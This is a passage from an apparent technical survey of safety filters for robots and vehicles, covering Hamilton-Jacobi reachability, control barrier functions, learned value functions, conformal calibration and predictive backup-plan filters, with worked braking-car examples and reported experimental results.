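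As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation:

min{∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), margin(x) − V} = 0.

Here u is the action, w is the disturbance, and f gives the rate of change of the state. The equation is named after William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi, and often also after Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit. The solver sets V equal to the margin at a final time and works backwards. At least one of the two terms in the braces must be zero. If the second is zero, the smallest margin is the present one. If the first is zero, the smallest margin may still be to come, and V stays constant under the best action and the worst disturbance.

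For many systems V stops changing once the horizon is long enough, so ∂V/∂t drops out of the equation. When the car brakes at rate b, its value function V = d − v²/20 changes at the rate −v(1 − b/10). This rate is zero under full braking and negative under any gentler braking, so its maximum is zero, as the equation requires.

The value function often has kinks, where ∇V does not exist. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a vehicle heading straight for the middle of an obstacle, where turning hard left and turning hard right are equally good. A weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, handles such points. A filter can use the slope from either side, and in their example both choices kept the vehicle safe.

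### Intervening at the last moment

The *least restrictive filter* applies the policy's proposed action while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, it applies the action that does most to keep V from falling. Any filter that guarantees safety has to block actions that lead out of the kernel, and in principle this one does not otherwise interfere.

On the grid, the filter has to check the car's next state, because the car can jump over the boundary in one step. Suppose the policy never brakes and the car starts 11 cells from the wall at speed 3. It coasts to 8 cells. Coasting again would take it to 5 cells, but stopping from speed 3 takes 6, so the filter brakes. The car is then 5 cells away at speed 2, which is more room than it needs to stop, so the filter lets it coast to 3 cells. The filter then brakes twice, and the car stops at the wall. The commands were coast, brake, coast, brake,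 brake. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and on a real machine it can happen many times a second.

The filter also intervenes abruptly. In continuous time, a car travelling at 10 m/s under this filter does not brake until it is 5 metres from the wall, and then it brakes as hard as it can. If the filter reacts a tenth of a second late, the car has 4 metres left and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Kalisiak and van de Panne expected sudden overrides to disorient and frustrate a human at the controls. They addressed this by predicting the path several steps ahead and correcting it earlier, so the filter can choose milder corrections.

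Borquez and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated blimp that had to reach a goal among spherical obstacles, in wind of up to 0.5 m/s. The policy ignored the obstacles. Under the least restrictive filter, the commands jumped between their limits, and the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles because the coarse grid and finite time step delayed the switch. Another variant chose the action closest to the policy's proposal from those that kept V at zero. This made the commands smoother, but the blimp still clipped the obstacles.

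Their last filter applied the barrier-function rule, dV/dt ≥ −γV, everywhere. It kept the blimp clear of every obstacle. With γ = 0.75 the blimp took a winding, inefficient route, while with γ = 4 it passed fairly close to the obstacles. On a small wheeled robot, they raised the switching point of the other two filters from V = 0 to V = 0.05, which prevented accidental collisions. The least restrictive filter still made the robot turn as sharply as it could. They recommend the barrier-like filter with a high γ.

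Avoiding failure does not ensure that the machine completes its task, because the safest action is chosen without regard to the task. Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that their filters change only the current action without considering its long-term effects. Li describes a related calculation, the *reach-avoid* problem, which finds the states from which a system can reach a goal without entering the failure set on the way. The designer has to specify the goal before this computation starts and repeat the computation for each new goal.

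### What the grid costs

A solver stores V at every point of a grid covering the state space. At each backward step it estimates the slope of V from neighbouring points, finds the best action and the worst disturbance, updates the value, and caps it at the margin. It stops when the values barely change.

Each point takes little computation, but each new variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, three variables need a million, and six need a trillion, which take four terabytes to store at four bytes per value. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Borquez and colleagues used about 5.6 million points for the blimp's four variables, with only 21 values for its heading, roughly 17 degrees apart. For their wheeled robot's three variables, a grid spaced at 2 centimetres and 2 degrees had about 5.1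 million points.

Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables, with computation times of seconds to minutes. Li puts it at four or five, with times that can reach hours. Even a problem within these limits has to be solved again when the obstacles change, because the table is valid only for the failure set used to compute it. A robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would need a new table after every observation.

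*Decomposition* avoids much of this computation when a system splits into parts that do not affect one another. Li reports its use on a ten-variable model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying close to hover. Such a model has four variables for each horizontal direction and two for height. At 100 points per variable, the full grid would have 10²⁰ points, while three separate grids would have about 200 million in total.

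A system can be analyzed in separate parts only if its failure set also splits into those parts. A drone in an empty rectangular room is safe exactly when it can avoid the walls in each direction separately, provided that its controls for the three directions are independent. If there is a pillar in the middle of the room, the two horizontal directions have to be considered together, because the drone can pass the pillar on either side. Neural networks can replace the grid for larger systems, but without its formal guarantees.

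### Every valid fixed set lies inside the kernel

A fixed set S is valid if it is control-invariant and contains no failure states. From any state in S, some policy keeps the system in S, and therefore out of the failure set, forever. The viability kernel contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so it contains S. The kernel is itself a valid fixed set, so the union of all valid fixed sets is the kernel.

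A policy that stays inside a valid fixed set is therefore also safe under the recoverability definition. The converse holds only when the fixed set is the whole kernel, as it is for the car at k = 0.05.

Designers can also enlarge a safe set by combining several valid ones. At speeds up to 20 m/s, both d ≥ v²/2 and the two-second gap d ≥ 2v are valid for the car. The parabola requires less distance below 4 m/s and the gap requires less above it, so their union is larger than either set. The larger of the two margins describes this union, but it has a kink at 4 m/s, and barrier functions are usually defined to be smooth.

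Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend the definition to functions with kinks. They prove that the maximum of two such barriers is again a barrier if both use the same α. They also prove that their barriers are exactly the continuous functions that can guarantee both that the system stays in the set and that it does not approach the edge too fast. They point out that Nagumo's condition would be enough if the system only had to stay in the set.

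Two filters can protect the same set but brake differently if one limits the rate of approach. With k = 0.05 and a policy that never brakes, the least restrictive filter lets a car at 10 m/s get to 5 metres from the wall before intervening, while the barrier filter with γ = 1 intervenes at 15 metres. The barrier filter then increases the braking gradually and never brakes harder than about 5 m/s². This makes the ride more comfortable for passengers, but the filter overrides the policy at distances where the car is in no danger. As γ grows, the barrier filter becomes more like the least restrictive one.

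### Comparing the methods on one vehicle

Li tried both methods on a Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car started at (−5, 3), heading to the right at speed 1, and could turn at up to 3 radians per second. A round obstacle of radius 2 stood at (0, 2), between the car and a goal at (4, 2). Li included no disturbance, because the standard barrier method does not account for one.

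Both methods brought the car to the goal without a collision, but a single run with one obstacle and three state variables is an easy test and gives little evidence of which method is better. Li's comparison of their practical demands is more informative. Reachability handles general nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances, and a designer can add obstacles by merging them into the failure set. Its weakness is that the computation usually has to be done before the machine starts to move. A barrier filter runs in milliseconds and works on larger systems, but someone first has to find a valid barrier. Both methods need complete knowledge of the obstacles.

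### Turning a value function into a barrier

The two methods have complementary strengths, so one can compute V by reachability and then use it as a barrier function. Wherever V has a gradient inside the kernel, some action keeps V from falling, so V satisfies the barrier inequality there for every choice of α. Derajić notes that this argument fails at kinks, where V has no gradient, and does not cover states outside the kernel, where the usual definition also requires the inequality to hold. He therefore calls V a candidate barrier function.

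Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, changed the value function itself. The controller that comes with V never lets V decrease, which is too restrictive for a machine that has work to do. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives this as the reason why engineers usually activate such a controller only near the boundary. Choi and colleagues instead multiply each future margin by a growing factor before taking the minimum:

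B(x) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of e^(γt) · margin(x(t)).

The factor reduces the effect of a small margin that comes later, so the system may approach the edge gradually. For a car 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, V is 10 metres, because stopping takes 5. With γ = 1, B is 15 metres, because the car can keep its distance from shrinking faster than e^(−t). The factor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of a margin, and B and V therefore give the same safe set over any finite horizon. Choi and colleagues describe the controller based on B as less restrictive than the one based on V and less jerky than last-moment switching, but computing B still requires a grid.

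*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) uses the same kind of computation to repair barriers that people or neural networks have already produced. Its method, refineCBF, runs the same recursion but starts from the proposed barrier instead of the margin. On the small grid, successive sweeps bring both a cautious rule and an unsafe one to the kernel. The cautious rule d ≥ v² requires 9 cells at speed 3, which the sweeps reduce to 7 and then 6. The unsafe rule d ≥ v requires only 3 cells at that speed, which the sweeps raise to 5 and then 6.

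Tonkens and Herbert prove that each sweep leaves the barrier at least as safe as before, and that the process converges to a valid barrier. A robot could therefore use the barrier while the computer is still improving it, although a barrier that starts unsafe is guaranteed to be valid only once the process converges. The method can also adapt an old barrier to new conditions, such as stronger wind or weaker brakes. In their experience, it often converges faster than a method that starts from the margin. It still works on a grid, so they generally apply it to systems with six state variables or fewer. For larger systems, they expect to run out of memory before processing power.

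## Approximating reachability with neural networks

A neural network can store a value function V in far less memory than a grid. Derajić computed V on a grid of 1.28 million points for a robot driving near a pedestrian, then trained a network with 4,837 weights to reproduce it. The network takes a state and returns an estimate of V, the smallest margin to failure that occurs under the best policy from that state. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that a learned method had handled 18 state variables by 2019, about three times as many as a grid solver can. However, the network's estimate contains errors, and nobody knows in advance where they are.

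### Learning from experience

The 18-variable result came from Jaime Fisac and colleagues, who adapted reinforcement learning to reachability. In reinforcement learning, a network usually learns to estimate the sum of future rewards from recorded experience. Safety depends on the smallest future margin instead, so they used the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

V(x) = (1 − δ) · margin(x) + δ · min{margin(x), max over actions of V(next state)}.

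The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the recursion is the exact one the grid solver uses. That recursion also has wrong solutions, which the solver avoids by starting from the margin. An untrained network starts from random values, so it may converge to one of them.

With δ below 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between two guesses for V by at most δ. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 metres at any state. Taking the maximum over actions and then the minimum with the same margin cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by δ narrows it. With δ = 0.9, the guesses differ by at most 9 metres after one sweep and 8.1 after two. All starting guesses therefore converge to the same answer, which is the equation's only solution.

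The discounted value is never below the true V and often above it, because the equation gives extra weight to the current margin, which is never smaller than V. This makes the estimated safe set too large. The table shows the effect for the car on the small grid used earlier.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Estimate with δ = 0.98 | Estimate with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
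| 4 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 55 | 50.8 | 37.2 |

With δ = 0.9, a car moving at speed 4, nine cells from the wall, counts as safe even though it cannot stop in time. The error grows with speed because a faster car needs more steps to stop, and the discount gives later steps less weight. Raising δ reduces the error but slows convergence. The gap between two guesses halves about every 7 sweeps at δ = 0.9 and about every 34 at δ = 0.98.

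The network usually estimates Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x and the best actions afterwards. Each training step draws a recorded state, action and next state, calculates the right-hand side of the equation from the network's current estimates, and adjusts the weights to bring Q closer to the result. Training requires only these records, so the method also works on a *black-box* system, which engineers can run or simulate without knowing its equations of motion. A safety filter can then calculate Q for a proposed action and, if it is too low, switch to the action with the highest Q.

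The convergence proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. Correcting a network at one state also changes its output at others, so training can still end at a wrong answer.

### Learning from the equation or from solved examples

When engineers do know the equations of motion, they can train the network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation itself. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, picks random states and times instead of using a grid, puts the network's value and slopes into the equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network must also match the margin function at the final time. Training begins near that time and gradually works backwards, as a grid solver does.

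Without the requirement at the final time, a constant function can satisfy the steady form of the equation, because its slope is zero everywhere and its value only has to stay below the margin. A network can then score perfectly by returning −1000 for every state. Derajić trained ordinary networks on the steady equation alone for 15 simulated systems, and on 14 of them the networks classified every state as unsafe.

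Networks can also learn from problems that a grid solver has already solved. This suits a robot that would otherwise need a new grid solution after every observation. Derajić solved 40,000 problems with moving obstacles in advance. This took about 20 hours on two graphics cards, and training took another 15 hours. On the robot, a large network takes the current map as input and outputs the weights of a much smaller network in about two milliseconds. The controller can then query the small network many times before the next map arrives.

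### Learning only the correction

An ordinary network can make mistakes anywhere, even inside an obstacle that the robot has already detected. Derajić rules this out by using the fact that V can never exceed the current margin. The estimate has the form

V̂(x) = margin(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0.

The robot measures the margin directly, as its distance from the nearest obstacle, and the network learns only the correction r. The network's last layer cannot output a negative number, so V̂ never exceeds the margin. A state inside a known obstacle has a negative margin and is therefore never in the predicted safe set, even if the network is poorly trained.

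For the braking car, the correct r is the stopping distance, v²/20. If the network returned 12 metres instead of 20 for a car at 20 m/s, it would wrongly accept a car 15 metres from the wall, but it could never accept a car inside the wall. This protection covers only obstacles that the sensors have detected.

The correction is easier to learn than the whole value function because the network does not have to reproduce the shapes of the obstacles. In Derajić's comparison, networks that learned the correction were as accurate after about 10 rounds of training as ordinary networks were after 50. At the end of training, the overlap between the predicted and true safe sets (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) was 97.1 to 97.5 per cent for these networks and about 96.5 per cent for ordinary ones.

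Derajić then compared controllers that used these estimates with controllers that used only the distance to obstacles. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Test | With learned safe set | With distance only |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, six moving obstacles, planning 0.5 s ahead | 76% | 33% and 44% |
| The same, planning 3 s ahead | 82% | 74% and 80% |
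| Simulated quadrotor, obstacle size as in training | 91.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated quadrotor, new obstacle sizes | 90.5% | 45% |
| Real delivery robot, ten runs per method | 100% | 20% and 40% |

Where there are two figures, the lower is for a planner that only kept its planned path clear of obstacles, and the higher is for one that also limited how fast its distance to them could shrink. Both planners did much better when they planned further ahead. Derajić tuned the quadrotor's distance-based filter, an exponential barrier, by hand for the training environment and did not retune it for the new obstacles, which may explain part of its decline.

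On the delivery robot, the barrier value sometimes dropped slightly below zero. The robot was then outside its predicted safe set, where the theory does not guarantee safety, but the extra space Derajić had added around every obstacle prevented a collision.

To handle crowds, Derajić trained one network on a single robot and a single pedestrian, then combined its values for everyone nearby. Solving the reachability problem took about ten seconds, and training took about five and a half minutes. With 15 simulated pedestrians, the robot succeeded in about 82 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for the best of four other planners. The combination can still accept an unsafe state, such as one where the robot has to turn left to avoid one pedestrian and right to avoid another.

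### Thirteen state variables without a grid

All these networks learned from grid solutions, which limited them to about four state variables. Derajić's last method, VertexCBF, replaces the grid with a search. In many machines, the rate of change of V depends linearly on the action, so the best action at any instant is an extreme one. For the car, this is either no braking or full braking. A machine with several actuators has one extreme action for each combination of their limits.

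From each sampled state, the computer tries sequences of extreme actions and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. It finds the smallest margin along each sequence and uses the best of these as a training example. Trying actions at random works badly on some systems. A pendulum that starts to fall, for example, may need maximum torque for many steps in a row, which random sampling rarely produces.

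Derajić tested the method on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables. The main measure was the *false-safe rate*, the share of predicted-safe starting states from which the system failed when it followed the network's safest policy. The rate averaged below 1.2 per cent on every system, and was 1.07 per cent on the 13-variable quadrotor. On a seven-variable landing rocket it was 1.17 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a network trained on randomly sampled actions. On the seven systems small enough for a grid solver, the predicted and true safe sets overlapped by 93 to 99.8 per cent.

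The search has its own scaling problem, because each additional actuator doubles the number of extreme actions. Six actuators give 64 combinations, which was still manageable, but a humanoid robot has dozens of joints. The search must also extend far enough ahead. For an underwater vehicle, searching 0.8 seconds ahead, less than the vehicle's braking time, gave a false-safe rate of 3.9 per cent, while searching four seconds ahead gave about 1.2 per cent.

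### Why a learned boundary may not hold

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned boundary may not be control-invariant, even though the true one is. A system at the edge of the viability kernel has no safety margin, so even a small error in the boundary can lead to failure. Suppose a network places the car's boundary half a metre too close to the wall. At 20 m/s the car needs 20 metres to stop, but the network accepts it at 19.5 metres, and it hits the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

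A boundary that errs only on the cautious side can fail too. Suppose the network predicts that a car needs 20.5 metres to stop at 20 m/s and 7 metres at 10 m/s, when it actually needs 20 and 5. If the car starts 20.5 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully, it is 5.5 metres from the wall when it reaches 10 m/s. It has left the predicted safe set, and no allowed action could have kept it inside. This is a violation under the fixed-set definition but not under the recoverability definition, because the car can still stop. A filter that relies on the predicted set then has no valid action to choose.

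Barrier filters also use the slope of V̂, which can be wrong even where the value is nearly right. A ripple in the estimate with an amplitude and wavelength of one centimetre changes the slope by up to 6.3, when the true slope with respect to distance is 1. The filter could then respond in the wrong direction. Derajić therefore treats the accuracy of the value, the safe set and the slope separately, and considers collision-free experiments evidence of safety but not proof.

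*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of faulty barrier. An unsafe barrier describes a set that the system can stay in but that includes failure states, while an invalid barrier describes a set that excludes failure states but that the system cannot always stay in. Learning only a correction to the barrier keeps known failure states out of the set but does not make the set control-invariant.

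### Proving or repairing the boundary

The goal of formal verification is to prove that every state on the predicted boundary has an action that keeps V̂ from falling. A typical verifier divides the state space into boxes, bounds the network's value and slope within each box, and splits any box where these bounds neither prove nor disprove this condition.

The car shows why this is hard near the edge of the kernel. For the function d − kv², full braking gives a rate of change of −v + 20kv. Over a box of speeds from 10 to 12 m/s, simple interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences of v vary independently, so its lower bound is −12 + 200k. At k = 0.05, which gives the true kernel, this bound is −2, although the actual rate is zero. Smaller boxes bring the bound closer to zero, but it always stays below zero. At k = 0.06 the bound for the original box is zero and the proof succeeds. With such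 bounds, the verifier can certify a slightly smaller set but not the kernel itself.

The number of boxes can also grow as fast as the number of grid points. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 13 variables into ten intervals would give ten trillion boxes. Derajić did not verify the learned barriers and names verifying them as the natural next step.

Another option is to repair the value function. RefineCBF, described earlier, updates it across the whole grid. Tonkens and colleagues also present HJ-Patch, a faster method that updates it locally. Suppose that on the small grid a network gives required distances of 1, 3, 5 and 10 cells at speeds 1 to 4. The entry for speed 3 is wrong. If a car five cells away moves three cells and brakes, it is then two cells away at speed 2, which requires three. Raising the entry to 6 fixes this. The computer then has to check only the entries that depend on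 speed 3. Ten cells are still enough at speed 4, so the repair is complete.

The repair can follow one of two rules. The first only allows values to fall, which leads to the largest control-invariant set inside the network's proposed safe set. The second also allows values to rise as far as the margin, so it can recover safe states that the network had wrongly classified as unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues extend the guarantee to bounded disturbances and carry out repairs while the robot is moving. Their ground vehicles and quadcopters adapted to new obstacles and to wind that the original model did not include. But the repair still needs a grid, so it is of little help for a system with 13 variables.

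### Testing on sampled runs

Statistical testing can check a predicted safe set without a grid. Engineers draw starting states at random from the set, run the system from each one, and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. After that many successes, engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes 2,995 successes in a row. The required number of successes is the same for a system with 2 state variables as for one with 13.

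Such a test gives an average over the distribution from which the engineers drew the starting states, not a result for any particular state. A robot at work may visit the bad states more often than the test did. The runs must also resemble real use. Derajić's tests had a fixed duration, so they missed any later failures, and they used the network's own safest policy instead of the filter that would run on the robot.

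### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to decide how large a safety margin to add to a prediction. Suppose engineers let the braking car follow the network's safest policy from nine random states. In each run they compare the smallest margin that the network predicted with the smallest margin that occurred. Only overestimates are dangerous, so they record an underestimate as zero. In order of size, the nine errors in metres are

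0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5.

The engineers want the corrected prediction to hold at least 80 per cent of the time. They multiply 0.8 by 10, the number of runs plus one, to get 8, and take the eighth-smallest error, 0.9 metres. They subtract this error from each new prediction, so if the network predicts a margin of 2 metres, they rely on only 1.1 metres. The filter accepts a state only if its predicted margin is at least 0.9 metres.

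The rule works because, when the nine old errors and the new one are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and ties can only raise that chance. For 90 per cent, the engineers would use the ninth-smallest error, 1.5 metres. For 95 per cent, they would need at least 19 runs.

The guarantee holds whatever the network's design or accuracy, because a worse network gets a larger correction. But the 80 per cent is an average over calibration runs and new states, so all the failures could occur at high speed, or among the states that the filter accepts. The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive states in one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, and the filter changes which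 states the car visits.

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops this requirement by adjusting the correction during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a learned reachability filter. The designer chooses a target error rate α, and the filter keeps a working rate αₜ that changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

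Here errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the correction and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in their car experiment, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A lower working rate leads to a larger correction. In the braking example, a new error of 1.2 metres is a miss, so the working rate falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The same ranking rule then selects the largest of the ten errors recorded so far, and the correction grows from 0.9 to 1.5 metres. After too many misses, the correction becomes infinite and the system switches to the safest policy.

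The long-run share of misses then approaches α, regardless of the order in which errors occur. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.2, the share can exceed 20 per cent by at most 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee because it limits how often the prediction is wrong over time but does not prevent any single failure.

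The filter also cannot measure the true value of V during a drive. It compares each estimate with the same network's estimate one step later, so the guarantee concerns the network's consistency with itself. If the network is wrong in the same way at both steps, the filter does not detect an error.

Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on simulated cars that used images as input. In the harder task, a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. With a fixed threshold, the car spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network classified as unsafe. With the adaptive threshold, it spent 36 such steps at α = 0.2 and 20 at α = 0.1. Both kinds of filter greatly reduced the average number of goals reached, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and to 1.20 (α = 0.2) and 0.80 (α = 0.1) with the adaptive one. The step counts show that the car avoided states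 the network classified as unsafe, which is weaker evidence of safety than a count of collisions.

### Reaching a goal and staying there

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the reach-avoid problem for black-box systems with a condition called *strict reach-avoid-stay*. The robot must reach a target without failing on the way and never leave the target after first entering it. In one example, a four-legged robot must jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and remain safe.

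The condition combines the two definitions of safety. Until the robot arrives, it must stay in states from which it can still succeed, and from then on it must stay inside a set that the designers chose in advance.

Oh and colleagues train two value functions in turn. The first identifies the part of the target where the robot can remain safely forever. The second identifies the states from which it can reach that part without failing or entering the rest of the target too early. Training uses a discounted equation like the one above, with a second network that chooses the most harmful disturbance. The filter picks the action closest to the one the policy proposes that keeps the relevant value high enough. It doesn't need the equations of motion or the slope of V.

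For each filter, they simulated 1,000 jumps by the robot, which has 36 state variables, while the disturbance network pushed it with forces of up to 30 newtons.

| Filter | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the target safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

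The first filter was almost as safe as the third, but it hardly ever let the robot complete the jump. A real robot also completed the jump with the third filter. In simulation, a car using the third filter completed 98 per cent of its races without a collision, about the same as with the filter that only avoided failure. It made 9.6 lasting overtakes per race, compared with one under the failure-avoiding filter.

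Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact value functions, their filter preserves the robot's ability to succeed from almost every state where success is possible. They note that the proof does not automatically extend to learned value functions, and suggest conformal prediction as a check after training. In the jumping test, the robot failed to both cross and stay safe in about one run in eight.

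## Backup plans and the ability to return

A controller can avoid failure forever without knowing the viability kernel, as long as it always has one escape plan that works. Before each action, the braking car's controller only has to check that full braking afterwards would still stop the car short of the wall. This check takes one short simulation and needs neither a grid nor a trained value function. However, it rejects some safe states, because escaping from them may require a manoeuvre that the designers did not plan for.

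### Keeping a plan in reserve

A *predictive safety filter* turns this idea into a guarantee. When the policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and searches for a backup plan from there. The plan must avoid failure for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and end in a *terminal set*. If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the backup plan it found earlier.

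The terminal set has to lie inside the constraint set, and the designers must know a controller that keeps the system in the terminal set forever. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that small sets of this kind are much easier to find than large ones. For the car, the terminal set can be the states where it is stopped in front of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but it can circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft can drift around another on an orbit that never comes too close.

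If the guarantee holds at one step, it also holds at the next. A plan is valid from a state if it has n actions, keeps the system in the constraint set throughout, and ends in the terminal set. Suppose the filter starts with a valid plan u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

1. The policy proposes an action, and the filter predicts where it leads. If the filter finds a valid plan from that state, it applies the action and stores the new plan.
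2. If it finds none, it applies u₁ from the plan it already has. The remaining actions u₂, …, uₙ then lead from the new state through the constraint set into the terminal set.
3. That remainder is one action short, so the filter adds an action from the terminal controller. The system is already in the terminal set by then, and this action keeps it there. The filter again has a valid plan of n actions.
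4. Either way, the filter has a valid plan at the next moment, and the argument repeats. Every state with a valid plan lies in the constraint set, so the system never fails.

This proof holds however the policy chooses its actions. It also holds if the search for a new plan fails, for example because the solver runs out of time, since the filter then falls back on the stored plan. The proof assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly and that a valid plan exists at the start.

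The method in step 3 also turns any valid plan of n actions into one of n + 1, so a longer horizon can only add to the states the predictive filter accepts. These states form a control-invariant set, so the filter also satisfies the fixed-set definition, even though nobody has to write the set down. The set lies inside the kernel and grows towards it as the horizon lengthens. Stopping the filter's search early therefore only makes the filter more cautious, whereas stopping the grid solver early is dangerous.

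### Weak backups and short horizons

Some filters search for the best plan at every step, while others always simulate the same backup policy. The states from which that policy avoids failure are its *recoverable set*. If the car's backup policy brakes at only 5 m/s², the filter requires 40 metres of stopping distance at 20 m/s, although the car could stop in 20 metres.

A short horizon has a similar effect. Suppose the terminal set contains only stationary cars and the horizon is one second. Full braking slows the car by 10 m/s in that time, so the filter rejects every state with a speed above 10 m/s, even if the wall is a kilometre away. A larger terminal set helps, and the hand-chosen set d ≥ v²/2 is suitable. The table gives the distance the filter requires with this set at 20 m/s.

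| Horizon | Backup brakes at 10 m/s² | Backup brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 m | 200 m |
| 1 s | 65 m | 130 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 80 m |
| 4 s | 20 m | 40 m |

In one second of full braking, the car covers 15 metres and slows to 10 m/s. The terminal set requires another 50 metres at that speed, so the car needs 65 metres in total. The car stops after two seconds, so a longer horizon doesn't reduce the required distance any further. With the weaker backup, the required distance is at least 40 metres for any horizon.

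Designers can find a larger terminal set in advance or simulate further ahead while the machine runs. Hobbs and colleagues warn that long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model error. However, a simulation is easy to update when the surroundings change.

Leaving out the terminal set brings back the danger of a short look-ahead, because a crash may come just after the horizon ends. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safety on the Fly* that leaving it out does no harm if the smallest margin under the backup policy always occurs within the horizon. For the car, a horizon slightly longer than two seconds is enough at speeds up to 20 m/s. They add that engineers often omit the terminal set with good results.

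Knoedler and colleagues use the smallest margin under a backup policy as a barrier function, which they compute while the robot is running. Their filter then solves only a small quadratic program, which is no harder to solve with a longer horizon. A filter that optimises the whole plan needs computation that typically grows with the cube of the horizon, but it may find a better escape than the fixed backup policy does.

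Their approach needs the slope of the simulated margin as well as its value, and coarse time steps distort the slope much more. Take a spacecraft that approaches an object at 10 m/s, decelerates at 10 m/s², and keeps its thrusters on after it has stopped. It comes closest after one second, having covered 5 metres. A simulation with steps of 0.6 seconds puts the closest approach at 1.2 seconds and 4.8 metres. The distance is wrong by 4 per cent, but the slope with respect to speed, which equals the time of closest approach, is wrong by 20 per cent. Knoedler and colleagues greatly reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points.

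The backup policy can itself be a neural network. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a terminal set and a controller that keeps the system safe from there. It then trains a second policy to reach the terminal set without failing, against a network that chooses the worst disturbances. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates the learned backup and checks mathematically that no disturbance within the assumed limits could make it fail. Because of this check, a badly trained backup makes the filter reject more actions without letting unsafe ones through.

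### Policies that propose several plans

Most predictive filters stay as close as possible to one proposed action or trajectory. A learned policy may propose several, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, each with its own probability. A filter that follows only the most likely proposal can keep the system safe but prevent it from making progress.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) combines a learned policy's proposed plans into one probability distribution, with a peak around each plan. The filter looks for the most probable collision-free trajectory under this distribution. If an obstacle blocks the most probable plan, the filter can choose a trajectory near another peak without a separate rule for switching plans.

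They tested it on simulated parking, with four goals and a policy that proposed one approach to each. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the approaches that the policy initially preferred. With a two-second horizon, a filter that followed only the top proposal reached a goal in none of those 50 scenarios, because it could not redirect the car. With the same horizon, the new filter reached a goal in 99 of all 100 scenarios, and in the other the car stalled beside an obstacle. With a one-second horizon, it reached a goal in 98. The car never collided with either horizon under the new filter.

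Jun and Joa state their optimisation problem without a terminal set. The omission matters little in this test because their simulated car reaches any commanded speed within a tenth of a second. Its top speed is 3 m/s, so it can always stop within 30 centimetres. The same filter on a car with real brakes would need a terminal set or a long enough horizon.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers call this arrangement *run-time assurance*. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, flies the aircraft, and a simpler system takes over when necessary for safety. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safety argument covers only the simpler system, so engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the verification. This matters because commercial aviation requires strong safety evidence for any failure more likely than one in a billion. Showing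 a failure rate below one per billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free flight hours, by the same statistics as in the 299-run test.

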